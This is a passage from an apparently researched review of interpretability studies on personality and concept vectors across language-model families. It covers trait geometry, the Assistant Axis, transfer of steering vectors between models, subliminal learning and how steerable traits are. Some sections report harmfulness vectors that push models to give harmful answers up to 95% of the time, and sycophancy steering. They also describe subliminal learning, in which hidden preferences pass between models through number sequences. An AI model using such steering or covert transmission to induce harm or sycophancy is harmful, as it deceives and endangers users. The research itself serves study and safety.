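Random sets of the same size averaged about 0.07. The groups came from Qwen's vectors, so Qwen should have somewhat higher values, but the other models' values are surprisingly close.

### Is it only good against bad?

The models might agree simply because each one separates desirable traits from undesirable ones. Scherbakov and colleagues looked for the main directions, or modes, along which the 1,036 vectors vary. The leading mode runs from concepts such as earning trust and collaboration to their opposites, so they named it valence. It accounts for 23 to 25% of the variation in each model. The next five modes concern order and boundaries, authenticity, self-expansion (seeking influence and status), epistemic humility (admitting uncertainty) and traditionalism.

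Valence affects the table of cosines more than its 24% share suggests. All the vectors have length 1, so a mode's contribution to the average squared cosine is the square of its share. In Qwen, valence contributes 0.238², or about 0.057. All the modes together contribute about 0.097, or 1/10.3, based on the paper's estimate of 10.3 effective modes, so valence accounts for almost 60% of the total. Many of the signs also depend on whether a contrast happens to list its good side first, as in *earning trust versus breaking trust*, or second, as in *exploitation versus mutual respect*.

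Two models that agreed only about valence would have tables that correlated at about 0.6. The typical correlation of 0.987 requires agreement on most of the rest too. Each of Qwen's six leading modes also matched the mode of the same rank in the other two models, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 between the concepts' positions on them.

Scherbakov and colleagues also compared valence with the sentiment of product reviews. They subtracted the average activation on one-star Amazon reviews from the average on five-star reviews. The resulting direction had a cosine of about 0.3 with the mean of the concept vectors, which closely follows the valence mode. This similarity is far above chance, but the two directions are still more than 70 degrees apart, so valence here includes much more than a happy tone.

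### Similar neighbours, different words

Researchers can also describe a vector by the words it makes more likely. Multiplying the vector by the model's output matrix gives every token a score, and researchers often use the highest-scoring tokens as a rough label. The models look very different by this measure.

For each concept, Scherbakov and colleagues compared the top 20 words from pairs of models, dividing the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across the two lists. The average overlap was 0.028, or about one shared word per list of 20, compared with 0.001 for lists from different concepts. Restricting the lists to English content words and ignoring word endings raised the overlap only to 0.055, against a chance level of 0.004.

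One reason is that models can express the same idea with different tokens. For *instant gratification*, Qwen's list included *fast*, *hurry* and *immediately*. Llama's included *fast*, *immediate* and word fragments such as *apid*, and Gemma's included *immediately* and *cepat*, Indonesian for "fast". Qwen's vector for cooperation promoted the Korean word for "together" and the Japanese word for "mutually", although none of the stories were in Korean or Japanese.

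The overlap between models' top words for a concept was also a poor guide to how similar the concept's neighbours were in those models (the correlation was −0.06). The top words come from applying the output matrix to vectors from the middle of the network, which skips the later layers that normally transform the activation before the model outputs a word. A researcher who compared two warmth vectors by their top words could easily conclude that the models represent warmth differently when their tables of cosines are almost the same.

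### How much comes from using the same stories?

All three models processed the same stories, so some of their agreement may come from the stories themselves. If the stories about warmth and the stories about kindness both happen to end cheerfully, the warmth and kindness vectors will be similar in any model that represents cheerfulness, whether or not it relates warmth to kindness in general.

The text contains enough information for this to happen. Scherbakov and colleagues built a simple scorer from the frequencies of words and two-word phrases in the English stories, without using a language model. It separated the two sides of a contrast with a median AUROC of 0.986. A table of cosines between these word-frequency vectors would be a useful baseline. If it closely matched the models' tables, the agreement between models would be much less interesting.

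In a masking test on Qwen3-8B, most concept vectors didn't depend on a few telltale words. For ten concepts, the researchers took the 60 words that best distinguished the two sides, replaced them with neutral nouns such as *thing* and *place*, and extracted the vectors again. Eight of the new vectors had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals. The cosine was 0.91 for *universalism* and 0.78 for *utilitarian push*. Replacing other words left every cosine at 0.98 or above. But the masked stories keep their plots, mood and style, any of which could make two concepts look related.

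The dataset allows a stricter test because two language models each wrote half of its stories. One could extract Qwen3-8B's vectors from the stories by one model and Llama's vectors from the stories by the other, then compare the tables. Changing which model wrote the stories rotates an individual vector by about 30 degrees, but the tables might still agree if related vectors rotate in the same way.

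Scherbakov and colleagues conclude that, for broad questions about how concepts cluster, any one of the three models can stand in for the others, "removing the need for cross-model validation". That seems too strong, because the models are similar in size and design, and agreement on shared stories doesn't guarantee agreement on the text they write themselves.

### Roles and traits in larger models

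*The Assistant Axis* used larger models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B), and each model wrote its own texts. The study's main purpose was to find where a chatbot's default character lies among all the characters it could play.

The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to create 275 roles, such as *gamer*, *oracle* and *hive*, and to write five system prompts for each. Every model answered 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. One question was how the model viewed people who take credit for others' work. A judge model then classified each answer as fully in character, partly in character (the model still called itself an AI) or not in character.

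For each role, the researchers averaged the model's middle-layer activations separately over answers with full role-play and answers with partial role-play, using only groups with at least ten usable answers. A role could therefore have two vectors, and each model had 377 to 463 in total. The researchers subtracted the mean of all the vectors and computed the principal components of what remained. They did the same with difference-in-means vectors for 240 traits.

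Two models were compared by taking the cosine of every role with a component in each model, then correlating the two lists. Like the tables of cosines, this method avoids comparing coordinates.

| Component | Qwen and Llama | Gemma and the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Roles, first | above 0.92 | above 0.92 |
| Roles, second | 0.89 | below 0.61 |
| Roles, third | 0.56 | near 0 |
| Traits, first | above 0.81 | 0.93 with Qwen, above 0.81 with Llama |
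| Traits, second | 0.86 | above 0.70 |
| Traits, third | 0.91 | above 0.72 |

The first role component runs from dramatic or fantastical characters, such as *bard*, *ghost* and *leviathan*, to professional ones, such as *evaluator*, *reviewer* and *consultant*. The default assistant lies within 3% of the full range from the professional end, but somewhere in the middle on each of the next nine components. The researchers therefore define an Assistant Axis as the mean activation of the default assistant minus the mean of the fully played roles. At the middle layers, this axis has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component. They recommend using this axis rather than the first component in other models, where the first component might represent something else.

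The scoring may have helped to produce this component. Some vectors come from answers in which the model still calls itself an AI and others from answers in which it doesn't, which builds a contrast between assistant-like and other text into the set. The trait vectors have no such split, but their first component is similar, running from *calm*, *methodical* and *conscientious* to *flippant*, *mercurial* and *bitter*. In Llama it is closer to a contrast between agreeable and antagonistic.

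Beyond the first component, the roles in Gemma follow a different pattern from those in Qwen and Llama. Gemma's second component runs from informal characters such as *bartender* and *podcaster* to systematic ones such as *synthesizer* and *theorist*. The second component in Qwen and Llama runs from collective beings such as *swarm* and *hive* to individuals such as *teenager* and *procrastinator*.

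Some of these differences may be smaller than they look, because the comparison pairs components by rank, which depends on how much variance each one explains. When two components explain similar amounts, a small change in the data can swap or blend them. Gemma's third role component, for example, might correspond to Llama's fifth. The difference in the number of components is more robust. Explaining 70% of the variance among roles took 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama, even though Llama had the fewest vectors.

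In *The Assistant Axis*, traits were more consistent than roles across models, with no correlation below 0.70 among the first three components. The agreement is lower than the 0.93 to 0.99 for the modes in *Feature Stories*, which is expected if shared texts inflate agreement. But the studies also differ in their models, traits and methods of matching components, so the gap can't be attributed to the texts alone. The models in *The Assistant Axis* also shared prompts and questions, though not answers. The safest conclusion is that the broadest dimensions of personality are still similar across families when each model writes its own answers.

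Studies differ on which dimension is broadest. Geng and colleagues found intellectual competence, Scherbakov and colleagues found valence, and *The Assistant Axis* found resemblance to the assistant. These may overlap, since developers train assistants to be competent and kind. But the result also depends on which traits or characters a study includes. A list with many wizards and ghosts will produce a dimension with a fantastical end, and one with many safety concepts will produce a dimension that separates cooperation from sabotage. Agreement between models on such a dimension is better evidence of a shared arrangement than the name a researcher gives it.

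Models that arrange traits in the same way can still have different personalities. The traits most similar to the default assistant included *calm* and *methodical* in Gemma, *pensive* and *educational* in Qwen, and *patient* and *diplomatic* in Llama.

### Base models

The similarity between families could come from pretraining, since developers train on much of the same public text, or from post-training, since they all try to make a helpful assistant. *The Assistant Axis* tested this in two ways.

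The researchers ran the answers from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 27B through its base model and extracted the role vectors again. The two models share a coordinate system, so their directions can be compared as well as their arrangements. The base model's first three components had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with their counterparts in the instruction-tuned model, and the default assistant again lay at one end of the first component. This suggests that the main dimensions exist before post-training.

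The study also reports cosines above 0.99 between the base and instruction-tuned vectors for every role. These are less informative if the vectors are raw means, without the average over roles subtracted. All activations at a layer tend to share a large component, so the vectors for two different roles could also have a cosine near 1. The base model was also given text that the instruction-tuned model had written, so the result concerns how the base model represents that text and doesn't establish that it would play the roles in the same way.

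In the other test, the researchers extracted the Assistant Axis from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, then used it to steer the base models as they completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". Steering towards the assistant produced more completions about therapists and consultants in both families, and fewer about people with a spiritual or religious purpose. Both models also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful.

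Among the other traits, Gemma's completions became less extraverted and less neurotic, while Llama's became less open. The axis therefore seems to build on helpful human characters that both base models learned from text, but those characters have somewhat different traits in each family.

### How strongly the Big Five overlap

The same traits can be close together in two models, but closer in one than in the other. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) published the cosine similarities between the Big Five trait vectors in four models. They extracted each vector from 200 contrasting pairs of texts and averaged the similarities over the middle layers, which start about a quarter or a third of the way through the network and end about three-quarters of the way through.

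| Pair of traits | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness, conscientiousness | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Openness, extraversion | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Openness, agreeableness | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Conscientiousness, extraversion | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Conscientiousness, agreeableness | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Extraversion, agreeableness | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
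| Openness, neuroticism | −0.24 | −0.04 | −0.11 | −0.34 |
| Conscientiousness, neuroticism | −0.36 | −0.47 | −0.30 | −0.50 |
| Extraversion, neuroticism | −0.39 | −0.30 | −0.31 | −0.51 |
| Agreeableness, neuroticism | −0.07 | 0.01 | −0.11 | −0.29 |

The mean cosine between trait directions is 0.215 in Qwen3.5-9B and 0.146 in Qwen3.5-27B, compared with 0.090 in Llama and 0.078 in Gemma. Li and colleagues conclude that traits are more entangled in the Qwen models. They are right, but the mean is a poor measure of entanglement because the negative cosines for neuroticism cancel out the positive ones. The mean absolute cosine is 0.38 in Qwen3.5-9B, 0.47 in Qwen3.5-27B, 0.30 in Llama and 0.24 in Gemma. By this measure, traits are most entangled in Qwen3.5-27B, which the ordinary mean places well below Qwen3.5-9B.

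The average cosine between traits also depends on the layer. In Llama, it fell by 0.108 from the earliest of these layers to the latest, almost as much as the 0.125 gap between the means for Llama and Qwen3.5-9B. In Gemma, it fell by only 0.018. How different the families look could therefore depend on which layer is used for the comparison.

Li and colleagues also correlated the tables and concluded that all four models preserve the same geometry. The six correlations ranged from 0.898 to 0.986, all with p-values below 0.001. These are much weaker evidence than the similar figures from Feature Stories, because each table contains only ten cosines. There are 120 ways to assign five labels, so a permutation test could not give a p-value below 1/120, or about 0.008. Li and colleagues must have treated the ten pairs as independent to get their published p-values.

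Neuroticism also accounts for much of the agreement. It is the only one of the five traits that people usually consider undesirable, so its cosines with the others are almost all negative. Reversing its vector, as if the trait were calmness, doesn't change the models but makes nearly all the cosines positive. In a recalculation from the published tables, this reversal lowers the correlation between Llama and Gemma from 0.90 to 0.66, and the six correlations then range from 0.49 to 0.90.

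The choice between neuroticism and calmness also changes which models look most alike. With neuroticism, the two Qwen models have the highest correlation, 0.986, which suggests that models in a family share a distinctive arrangement. With calmness, their correlation is only 0.79, and the highest is 0.90, between Llama and Qwen3.5-27B. Five traits are too few to settle whether models in the same family are more alike than models from different families.

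### Are personality traits independent directions?

Feng and colleagues claim that traits are "approximately orthogonal" directions, which is hard to reconcile with the table above, where most of the cosines are far from zero. They studied a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but they also found exceptions. For example, *nervous* and *careless* had a positive cosine, which they attribute to descriptions of anxious people as distracted or clumsy.

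Their main evidence for independence is the experiment in which they varied compassion while holding outgoingness constant. Each added multiple of the *compassionate* vector raised agreeableness by an average of 5.3 points and extraversion by only 0.6, a ratio of nearly nine to one. The unsteered model was already very agreeable, which limited the increase in agreeableness, so the true ratio may be larger. But extraversion and agreeableness are easy to separate, since the cosine between them is only 0.03 in Llama and 0.06 in Gemma, according to the tables from Li and colleagues. Conscientiousness and agreeableness would have been a harder test.

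*Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the Big Five share a small subspace, and notes that some of these traits, such as openness and extraversion, are correlated in people. For each trait, the researchers subtracted the mean activation on 5,000 texts low in the trait from the mean on 5,000 texts high in it, and combined the results from several layers into one vector. They computed the principal components of the five vectors in Llama-3-8B, two Mistral models and Qwen2.5-14B. Three components explained 93 to 96% of the variance.

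For comparison, three components would explain 60% of the variance among five perpendicular vectors of equal length, or 75% if the calculation first subtracts their mean, as it usually does. The observed values are clearly higher, so the traits overlap, and by a similar amount in all four models. But with only five vectors, "low-rank" describes a modest departure from independence.

In *The Assistant Axis*, four components explained 70% of the variance among 240 trait vectors in Gemma and Qwen, while Llama needed seven. If the vectors were perpendicular and equally long, it would take about 168.

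Trait vectors can still steer a model when they overlap. Bhandari and colleagues projected the five vectors onto the shared three-dimensional subspace before using them, which keeps most of the overlap because five vectors can't all be perpendicular in three dimensions. When they steered Llama-3-8B up and down a trait, its scores for that trait on a personality questionnaire differed by an average of 2.64 points on a scale from 1 to 5. These scores don't measure how much the other four traits changed.

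Steering towards one trait should affect other traits by different amounts in different families, even when the pattern of traits is similar. Moving an activation one unit towards openness raises its projection onto conscientiousness by 0.63 in Qwen3.5-27B but by 0.25 in Gemma-3-27B. A developer who reused Gemma's correction for this overlap in Qwen would remove less than half of Qwen's overlap.

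The problem is greater for narrow traits. In Qwen3-8B, Scherbakov and colleagues found that the vector for warmth versus coldness had a cosine of 0.94 with empathy versus indifference, 0.89 with emotional availability versus withdrawal and 0.85 with care versus harm, compared with a median of 0.16 across all the other concepts. The vectors for warmth and empathy are still distinguishable, because the gap between them is several times the sampling error. But changing the author of the stories used to extract a vector typically makes a larger difference, with a cosine of about 0.87 between the two versions of the same vector. Two laboratories that extracted "warmth" from the same model with different texts could therefore get vectors further apart than one laboratory's vectors for warmth and empathy.

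## Can a trait direction be transferred from one model family to another?

Researchers can fit a map from one model's activations to another's, apply it to a trait direction, and steer the second model with the result. This works across families for concepts such as truthfulness, sentiment and refusal, in open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In the most careful comparison, the transferred vectors had 44 to 93% of the effect of the second model's own vectors. There is much less evidence on personality traits, and most of it concerns sycophancy.

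We can expect some transfer if model families arrange traits in similar ways. If the cosines between trait directions were identical in two models, a rotation or reflection would map every trait direction in one model onto its counterpart in the other. In real models the cosines are only similar, and a useful map has to be derived from something other than the trait vectors used to test it.

### Fitting a map between two models

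The researcher runs models A and B on the same texts and records both activations for each text x. Least squares then finds the matrix M and the offset b that make the total squared error as small as possible:

Σ ‖h_B(x) − M h_A(x) − b‖²

M can have different numbers of rows and columns, so the models' activations don't need to be the same length. Suppose model A has two entries, model B has three, and four texts give these activations:

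| Text | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 3, 1) |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | (0, −1, 1) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (−1, 1, 1) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (1, 1, 1) |

The matrix that turns (x, y) into (−y, 2x, 0), with the offset (0, 1, 1), fits all four texts exactly. Text 1, for example, gives (0, 2, 0) + (0, 1, 1) = (0, 3, 1). If model A's warmth direction is (2, 0), the matrix turns it into (0, 4, 0). The four texts don't have to be warm or cold for this to work. If model B's own warmth direction is (0, 4, 1), its cosine with the transferred direction is 0.97. The researcher then steers model B in the usual way with the transferred vector, v_B = M v_A.

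This step leaves out the offset b because a trait direction is a difference between activations, so b cancels in the subtraction. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025), which transfers vectors from small models to large ones, gives a formula that adds the offset anyway. In the example, this would turn the warmth vector into (0, 5, 1) and shift every other trait vector by the same irrelevant amount.

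### Eleven concepts in three models

In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) fitted maps between the chat versions of Llama2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama3.1-8B. They tested eleven concepts, including sycophancy, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), harmfulness, happiness and fear, with 128 to 1,000 examples for each. They first fitted each map on text about the concept being transferred, then repeated the test with maps fitted on a different concept.

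The table shows averages calculated from their published results for five of the concepts.

| Measure | No steering | Model's own vector | Transferred, map from same concept | Transferred, map from another concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers (%) | 1 | 95 | 94 | 51 |
| Happiness (0–10) | 5.0 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 6.3 |
| Fear (0–10) | 4.6 | 7.6 | 8.4 | 5.0 |
| Preference for corrigible answer (%) | 67 | 85 | 86 | 80 |
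| Preference for sycophantic answer (%) | 68.2 | 69.5 | 69.8 | 69.9 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that transferred vectors work about as well as a model's own, and that different concepts can share one map. They report 4 failures in 216 cases with maps from the same concept and 17 in 216 with maps from another. However, their tables contain only 108 transferred results of each kind, and 10 and 22 of these, respectively, are worse than no steering. Most transfers worked, but the effects in the last column are much weaker for harmfulness, happiness and fear. Some of this drop could come from the steering strength, which they chose by hand for these concepts. The sycophancy results are weak evidence about transfer, because even the models' own vectors raised sycophancy by only about one point.

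### Fitting a map on the trait itself

When a map is fitted on text for the same concept, the close match between the transferred vector and the second model's own vector is weaker evidence than it looks. The text for one concept supplies at most about 2,000 pairs of activations, and each activation has more than 3,500 entries. With fewer pairs than entries, least squares can usually fit every pair exactly. The map then sends the first model's average activation on harmful text to the second model's average on that text, and does the same for harmless text. The transferred difference in means therefore equals the second model's own vector, however the two models represent harm.

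In the toy model, suppose the researcher fits a matrix on one warm text, (3, 1), and one cold text, (1, 1). Some matrix will always send them to any two chosen points in model B, so warmth would appear to transfer perfectly even if model B's activations were random numbers.

In the paper's most surprising result, a harmfulness vector that produced harmful answers at most 54% of the time in Qwen2-0.5B produced them 88% of the time after transfer to Qwen2-7B. Huang and colleagues describe this as a weak model controlling a strong one. But Qwen2-7B's own vector also produced them 88% of the time, so the map may simply have rebuilt that vector.

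Maps from another concept avoid this problem, so they are the paper's real evidence for transfer. But seven of the concepts use the same format of two-choice questions, and a map could learn how both models represent that format. Huang and colleagues also tried a random matrix, and the models then chose between the two answers almost at random. This shows that not every vector works, but the random matrix may have produced a vector so long that it would damage the model's answers whatever its direction. A better test would fit the map on neutral text and compare the transferred vector with a random one that disturbs the model equally.

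### Maps fitted on neutral text

*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fitted its maps by matching the vectors for 100,000 tokens in the two models' output matrices, using no trait text. The number of tokens far exceeds the number of entries in each vector. With these maps, vectors from Llama-3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters steered the 8-billion-parameter model. For most of the seven behaviours, including sycophancy, the effect was similar to that of the larger model's own vector. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) took vectors that change the language of a reply in Gemma-2 2B and transferred them to Gemma-2 9B. Both results are for models of different sizes within one family.

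In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested transfer in both directions between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. They fitted maps between the models on 12,800 neutral Wikipedia texts and used them to transfer difference-in-means vectors for truthfulness and positive sentiment. To make the comparison fair, they steered with each vector at a strength that changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. The table gives each transferred vector's effect as a percentage of the effect of the receiving model's own vector.

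| From and to | Truthfulness | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 64 | 93 |
| Llama to Gemma | 44 | 72 |
| Qwen to Llama | 54 | 65 |
| Qwen to Gemma | 53 | 70 |
| Gemma to Llama | 62 | 70 |
| Gemma to Qwen | 69 | 81 |

The maps were fitted without examples labelled for truth or sentiment, so these effects are good evidence that the families represent both concepts in related ways. The relation may be closer than these effects suggest, because some of the lost effect probably comes from imperfect maps. The maps explained 48 to 70% of the variation in the receiving model's activations on new neutral text, but only 13 to 47% on the texts about truth and sentiment.

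In 10 of the 12 cases, the transferred vector was more similar to the receiving model's own vector than shuffled labels would produce. The exceptions were the two sentiment vectors transferred into Gemma. Their cosines with Gemma's own vector were −0.17 and −0.02, yet they had 72% and 70% of its effect, so a low cosine did not mean that the transfer had failed. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that most of Gemma's own vector lies along directions unrelated to sentiment. In support of this, that vector separated positive from negative reviews with an AUROC of only 0.63.

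Another experiment tested a direction that makes a model more likely to say it doesn't know. Each model's own vector turned 18 to 44% of uncertain wrong answers into "I don't know", while a random push that disturbed the model equally turned 1 to 9%. Vectors from the other models had 30 to 79% of the effect of the model's own vector.

### Transferring a readout

Transferring a direction for reading out a trait requires a different calculation. To score one of model B's activations with model A's probe, one first translates the activation into model A's coordinates, using a separate map M′ fitted from B to A, and then applies the probe w_A. This is the same as using the following probe in model B:

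w_B = M′ᵀ w_A

The superscript ᵀ means swapping the matrix's rows and columns. Sadeghi and Becker found that probes transferred this way kept 81 to 91% of their advantage over chance. When they used the steering calculation for a probe, every transfer into Gemma kept at most 17% of that advantage. A developer who wants both to monitor and to steer a trait in a new model would therefore need to transfer two vectors.

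Probes seem to transfer better than steering vectors, but the difference is uncertain. The models' own probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, so close to the maximum of 1 that even a large loss of separation hardly lowers the score. On a scale without this ceiling, the transferred probes kept 65 to 79% of the separation, which overlaps with the range for steering.

### Using reference prompts instead of a fitted map

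Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, transferred directions without fitting a map. They chose 300 general prompts, called anchors, and computed the cosine between a behaviour's direction and each anchor's activation. These 300 cosines have the same meaning in every model, so Kim and Han could average them over several families. To build a vector for a new model, they multiplied each anchor's activation in that model by its average cosine and added the results. For example, if there were only two anchors and warmth had average cosines of 0.6 and −0.2 with them, the new vector would be 0.6 times the first activation minus 0.2 times the second.

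They applied this method to ten behaviours and topics in Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Gemma models. A refusal vector built from the other four families worked in Mistral-7B. The refusal rate was 22 percentage points higher with the strongest push towards refusal than with the strongest push away from it on prompts like those used for extraction, and 43 and 46 points higher on two other benchmarks. A random vector had almost no effect. Transferred vectors for sentiment and emotion also worked as intended, while those for bias gave erratic results, as did Mistral's own bias vectors.

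Kim and Han say the method needs no labelled examples from the new model. But they chose the layer to use in each model to maximise agreement between families, and measuring that agreement seems to require labelled examples from every model.

The lists of cosines for the same behaviour had an average similarity of 0.79 among four of the families, but only 0.19 between Gemma and the others. The anchor method may work poorly on Gemma's activations. Gemma probably doesn't represent behaviours in a unique way, since Scherbakov and colleagues found that a Gemma 2 model of the same size arranged its concepts much as Qwen and Llama do, and Sadeghi and Becker transferred vectors into and out of Gemma 3 with fair success.

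### How far this covers personality

None of these studies transferred a vector for warmth, humour or any of the Big Five between families. The closest result is for sycophancy. Kim and Han trained classifiers on activations from other families, and these recognised sycophancy prompts with an AUROC of 1.00 in four families and 0.79 in Gemma. However, Kim and Han did not report steering sycophancy, and a perfect score suggests that the two sets of prompts differed in some obvious way.

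When a model refused to write the text needed to extract a persona vector, Zeng and colleagues used the vector from a related fine-tuned variant. The two models share activation coordinates, so the vector needed no map between them. The researchers leave open whether the overall pattern of traits carries over to other models.

A good test of whether trait directions transfer could copy the design of *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), which fits a rotation between models on the vectors for some words and tests it on other words that share no stem with them. It compares the results with random directions and with a rotation fitted on mismatched words. To test warmth this way, a researcher would need to leave all related traits out of the fitting, or fit the map on neutral text as Sadeghi and Becker did. Leaving out only warmth would not be enough, because the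 directions for empathy and warmth are almost the same in at least one model, so a map fitted on empathy has in effect already been fitted on warmth.

### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning appears to be evidence that traits do not transfer between families. Cloud and colleagues, who discovered it, told a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those numbers also came to prefer owls. This works mainly when the teacher and the student start from the same model, which would be surprising if every family represented such preferences in the same way.

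Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that instructing a teacher model to love an animal acts much like adding a fixed vector to its activations. Training a student model on 10,000 of the teacher's filtered number sequences shifted the student's activations in a similar direction. When they reset the student's activations along this direction to their original values, more than half of the acquired preference disappeared.

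Adding a vector changes a model's output in understandable ways, such as more talk of owls, and in arbitrary ways, such as slightly more sevens in a list of numbers. The arbitrary changes depend on accidents of the model's training. Suppose that pushing model A towards warmth makes it write more sevens, while pushing model B towards warmth makes it write more threes. If model B is trained on model A's numbers, it will shift in whatever direction makes model B write more sevens, which probably has nothing to do with warmth. A warmth vector could still make both models' replies warmer, and a linear map could convert one model's vector into the other's. Subliminal learning fails between these models because the training data contains only the numbers, without the map needed to interpret them.

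Blank and colleagues tested this explanation on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, using four animal preferences and six emotions. They steered each model with its own vector and measured whether this helped it predict text the other had written with the same trait. As expected, steering OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. Surprisingly, steering had no effect on OLMo's predictions of Qwen text that openly expressed the trait. This is some evidence that the vectors also differ in their meaningful effects, although two models could both sound happy while choosing different words. Steering helped with both kinds of text when both models were variants of OLMo-3-7B.

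The dependence on a shared model also appears when the student never sees the teacher's text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small Llama and Qwen student models write invented syllables or numbers, which a judge model with a favourite animal scored. When the judge came from the student's own base model, the student's preference shifted towards the judge's animal in 17 of 48 experimental conditions, though usually by very little. The preferences of judges from the other family also affected their scores, but these judges gave higher scores to different strings, and Kim and Choi detected no transfer.

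*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) offers the best evidence that preferences are related in partly similar ways across models, even though the numbers that carry a preference from teacher to student may work only within one model. Each teacher and student started from the same model, but Zhao and Zhong repeated the experiment in five models and measured how each teacher's preference affected the student's other preferences. A teacher that liked emerald, for example, could raise the student's preference for green even more than for emerald. They sorted the preferences into groups, such as shades of one colour, and compared the pattern of effects between groups across models. The median correlation between two models was 0.72 for cities, 0.59 for colours and 0.46 for animals.

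## Does the same trait respond to steering equally in different models?

The same trait often responds differently to steering in different models. In the broadest comparison so far, steering raised general personality traits almost twice as much in one open-weight model as in another, and the models differed on which of these traits responded at all. A comparison over a thousand concepts found nearly equal effects in three model families, but only on average. The result depends heavily on how strongly a model already shows the trait, how strong the steering is, and which layer it is applied to. In nearly all of this work, researchers steer each model with a vector from its own activations, so they don't need to map vectors between models.

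### Fifty-three traits in two models

Zeng and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Of the 53 traits they chose, 17 are for clinicians (such as empathy and premature reassurance), 8 are for elementary-school teachers (such as patience), and 9 are for agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. The other 19 are generic and include the Big Five.

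They extracted the vectors in the usual way, then added up to 2.5 times the raw vector at each of several layers. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, scored the answers from 0 to 100. Each trait's label depends on two numbers. The baseline is its average score without steering, and the gain is the effect of the strongest push:

gain = average over layers of (score at 2.5 − score at 0)

| Label | Baseline | Gain |
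|---|---|---|
| Natural | at least 70 | at most 10 |
| Steerable | below 70 | at least 10, with scores trending upwards at one layer or more |
| Intractable | below 70 | at most 10, or no usable vector |

Hyperbole, for example, had a gain of 42.3 in Qwen3-8B. Scores can't exceed 100, so its baseline was at most 57.7 and the trait is steerable. The rule has no label for a trait with a high baseline and a gain above 10, such as optimism in gpt-oss-20b, which had a baseline of 76.0 and a gain of 10.3. Zeng and colleagues treat optimism in that model as steerable.

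The table gives the number of steerable, natural and intractable traits in each group, in that order.

| Group | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b | Mean gain, Qwen3-8B | Mean gain, gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician (17) | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 18.4 | 11.6 |
| Generic (19) | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 | 21.4 | 11.3 |
| Teaching (8) | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 | 8.1 | 3.7 |
| Agentic (9) | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 3.8 | 2.4 |

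The generic counts for gpt-oss-20b add up to 18 because the model refused to write the examples needed to extract *evil*.

Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b have the same label for all nine agentic traits, seven of the eight teaching traits and 15 of the 17 clinician traits. Their labels must differ on at least 8 of the 18 generic traits they share, because gpt-oss-20b has four more traits labelled natural than Qwen3-8B and four labelled intractable, while Qwen3-8B has no intractable ones. Both models responded to steering for hyperbole, hallucination, sycophancy, sarcasm and impoliteness. The average gain was smaller in gpt-oss-20b, but hyperbole rose by 45.5 points there, slightly more than in Qwen3-8B. Hyperbole was also the only trait to rank among the five most steerable in both models.

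A psychologist who had not seen the steering results judged seven of the clinician traits desirable. Six, including empathy, trustworthiness and epistemic humility, were natural in both models. The seventh, an exploratory stance, which the psychologist considered desirable only in moderation, was steerable. None of the ten undesirable traits was natural. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a model's defaults follow the norms of its training, while steering mainly brings out departures from them. They also describe all ten undesirable traits as steerable, but their counts allow only nine, because each model had one intractable clinician trait.

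### Traits that are already near the maximum

Both models are already empathetic without steering, so their empathy scores have little room to rise. A trait with a baseline of 70 can gain at most 30 points, however well the vector controls it. A small gain therefore doesn't mean that the model has no empathy direction. Feng and colleagues' calmness vector is a clear example of this ceiling effect. Adding it hardly changed the calmness score, but subtracting it lowered the score sharply. Zeng and colleagues did not systematically subtract their vectors, so we can't tell from their gains whether a trait was at its ceiling or the vector didn't control it.

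Dividing each gain by the largest gain possible from its baseline would make traits easier to compare. Optimism in gpt-oss-20b rose by 10.3 of a possible 24 points, or 43%. Hyperbole rose by 45.5 points, which is 46% of the possible gain if it started at zero. Hyperbole's raw gain is more than four times optimism's, but the two could be nearly equal by this measure. This also weakens the conclusion that steering preferentially amplifies exaggerated and undesirable styles, because those traits start low and so have more room to rise.

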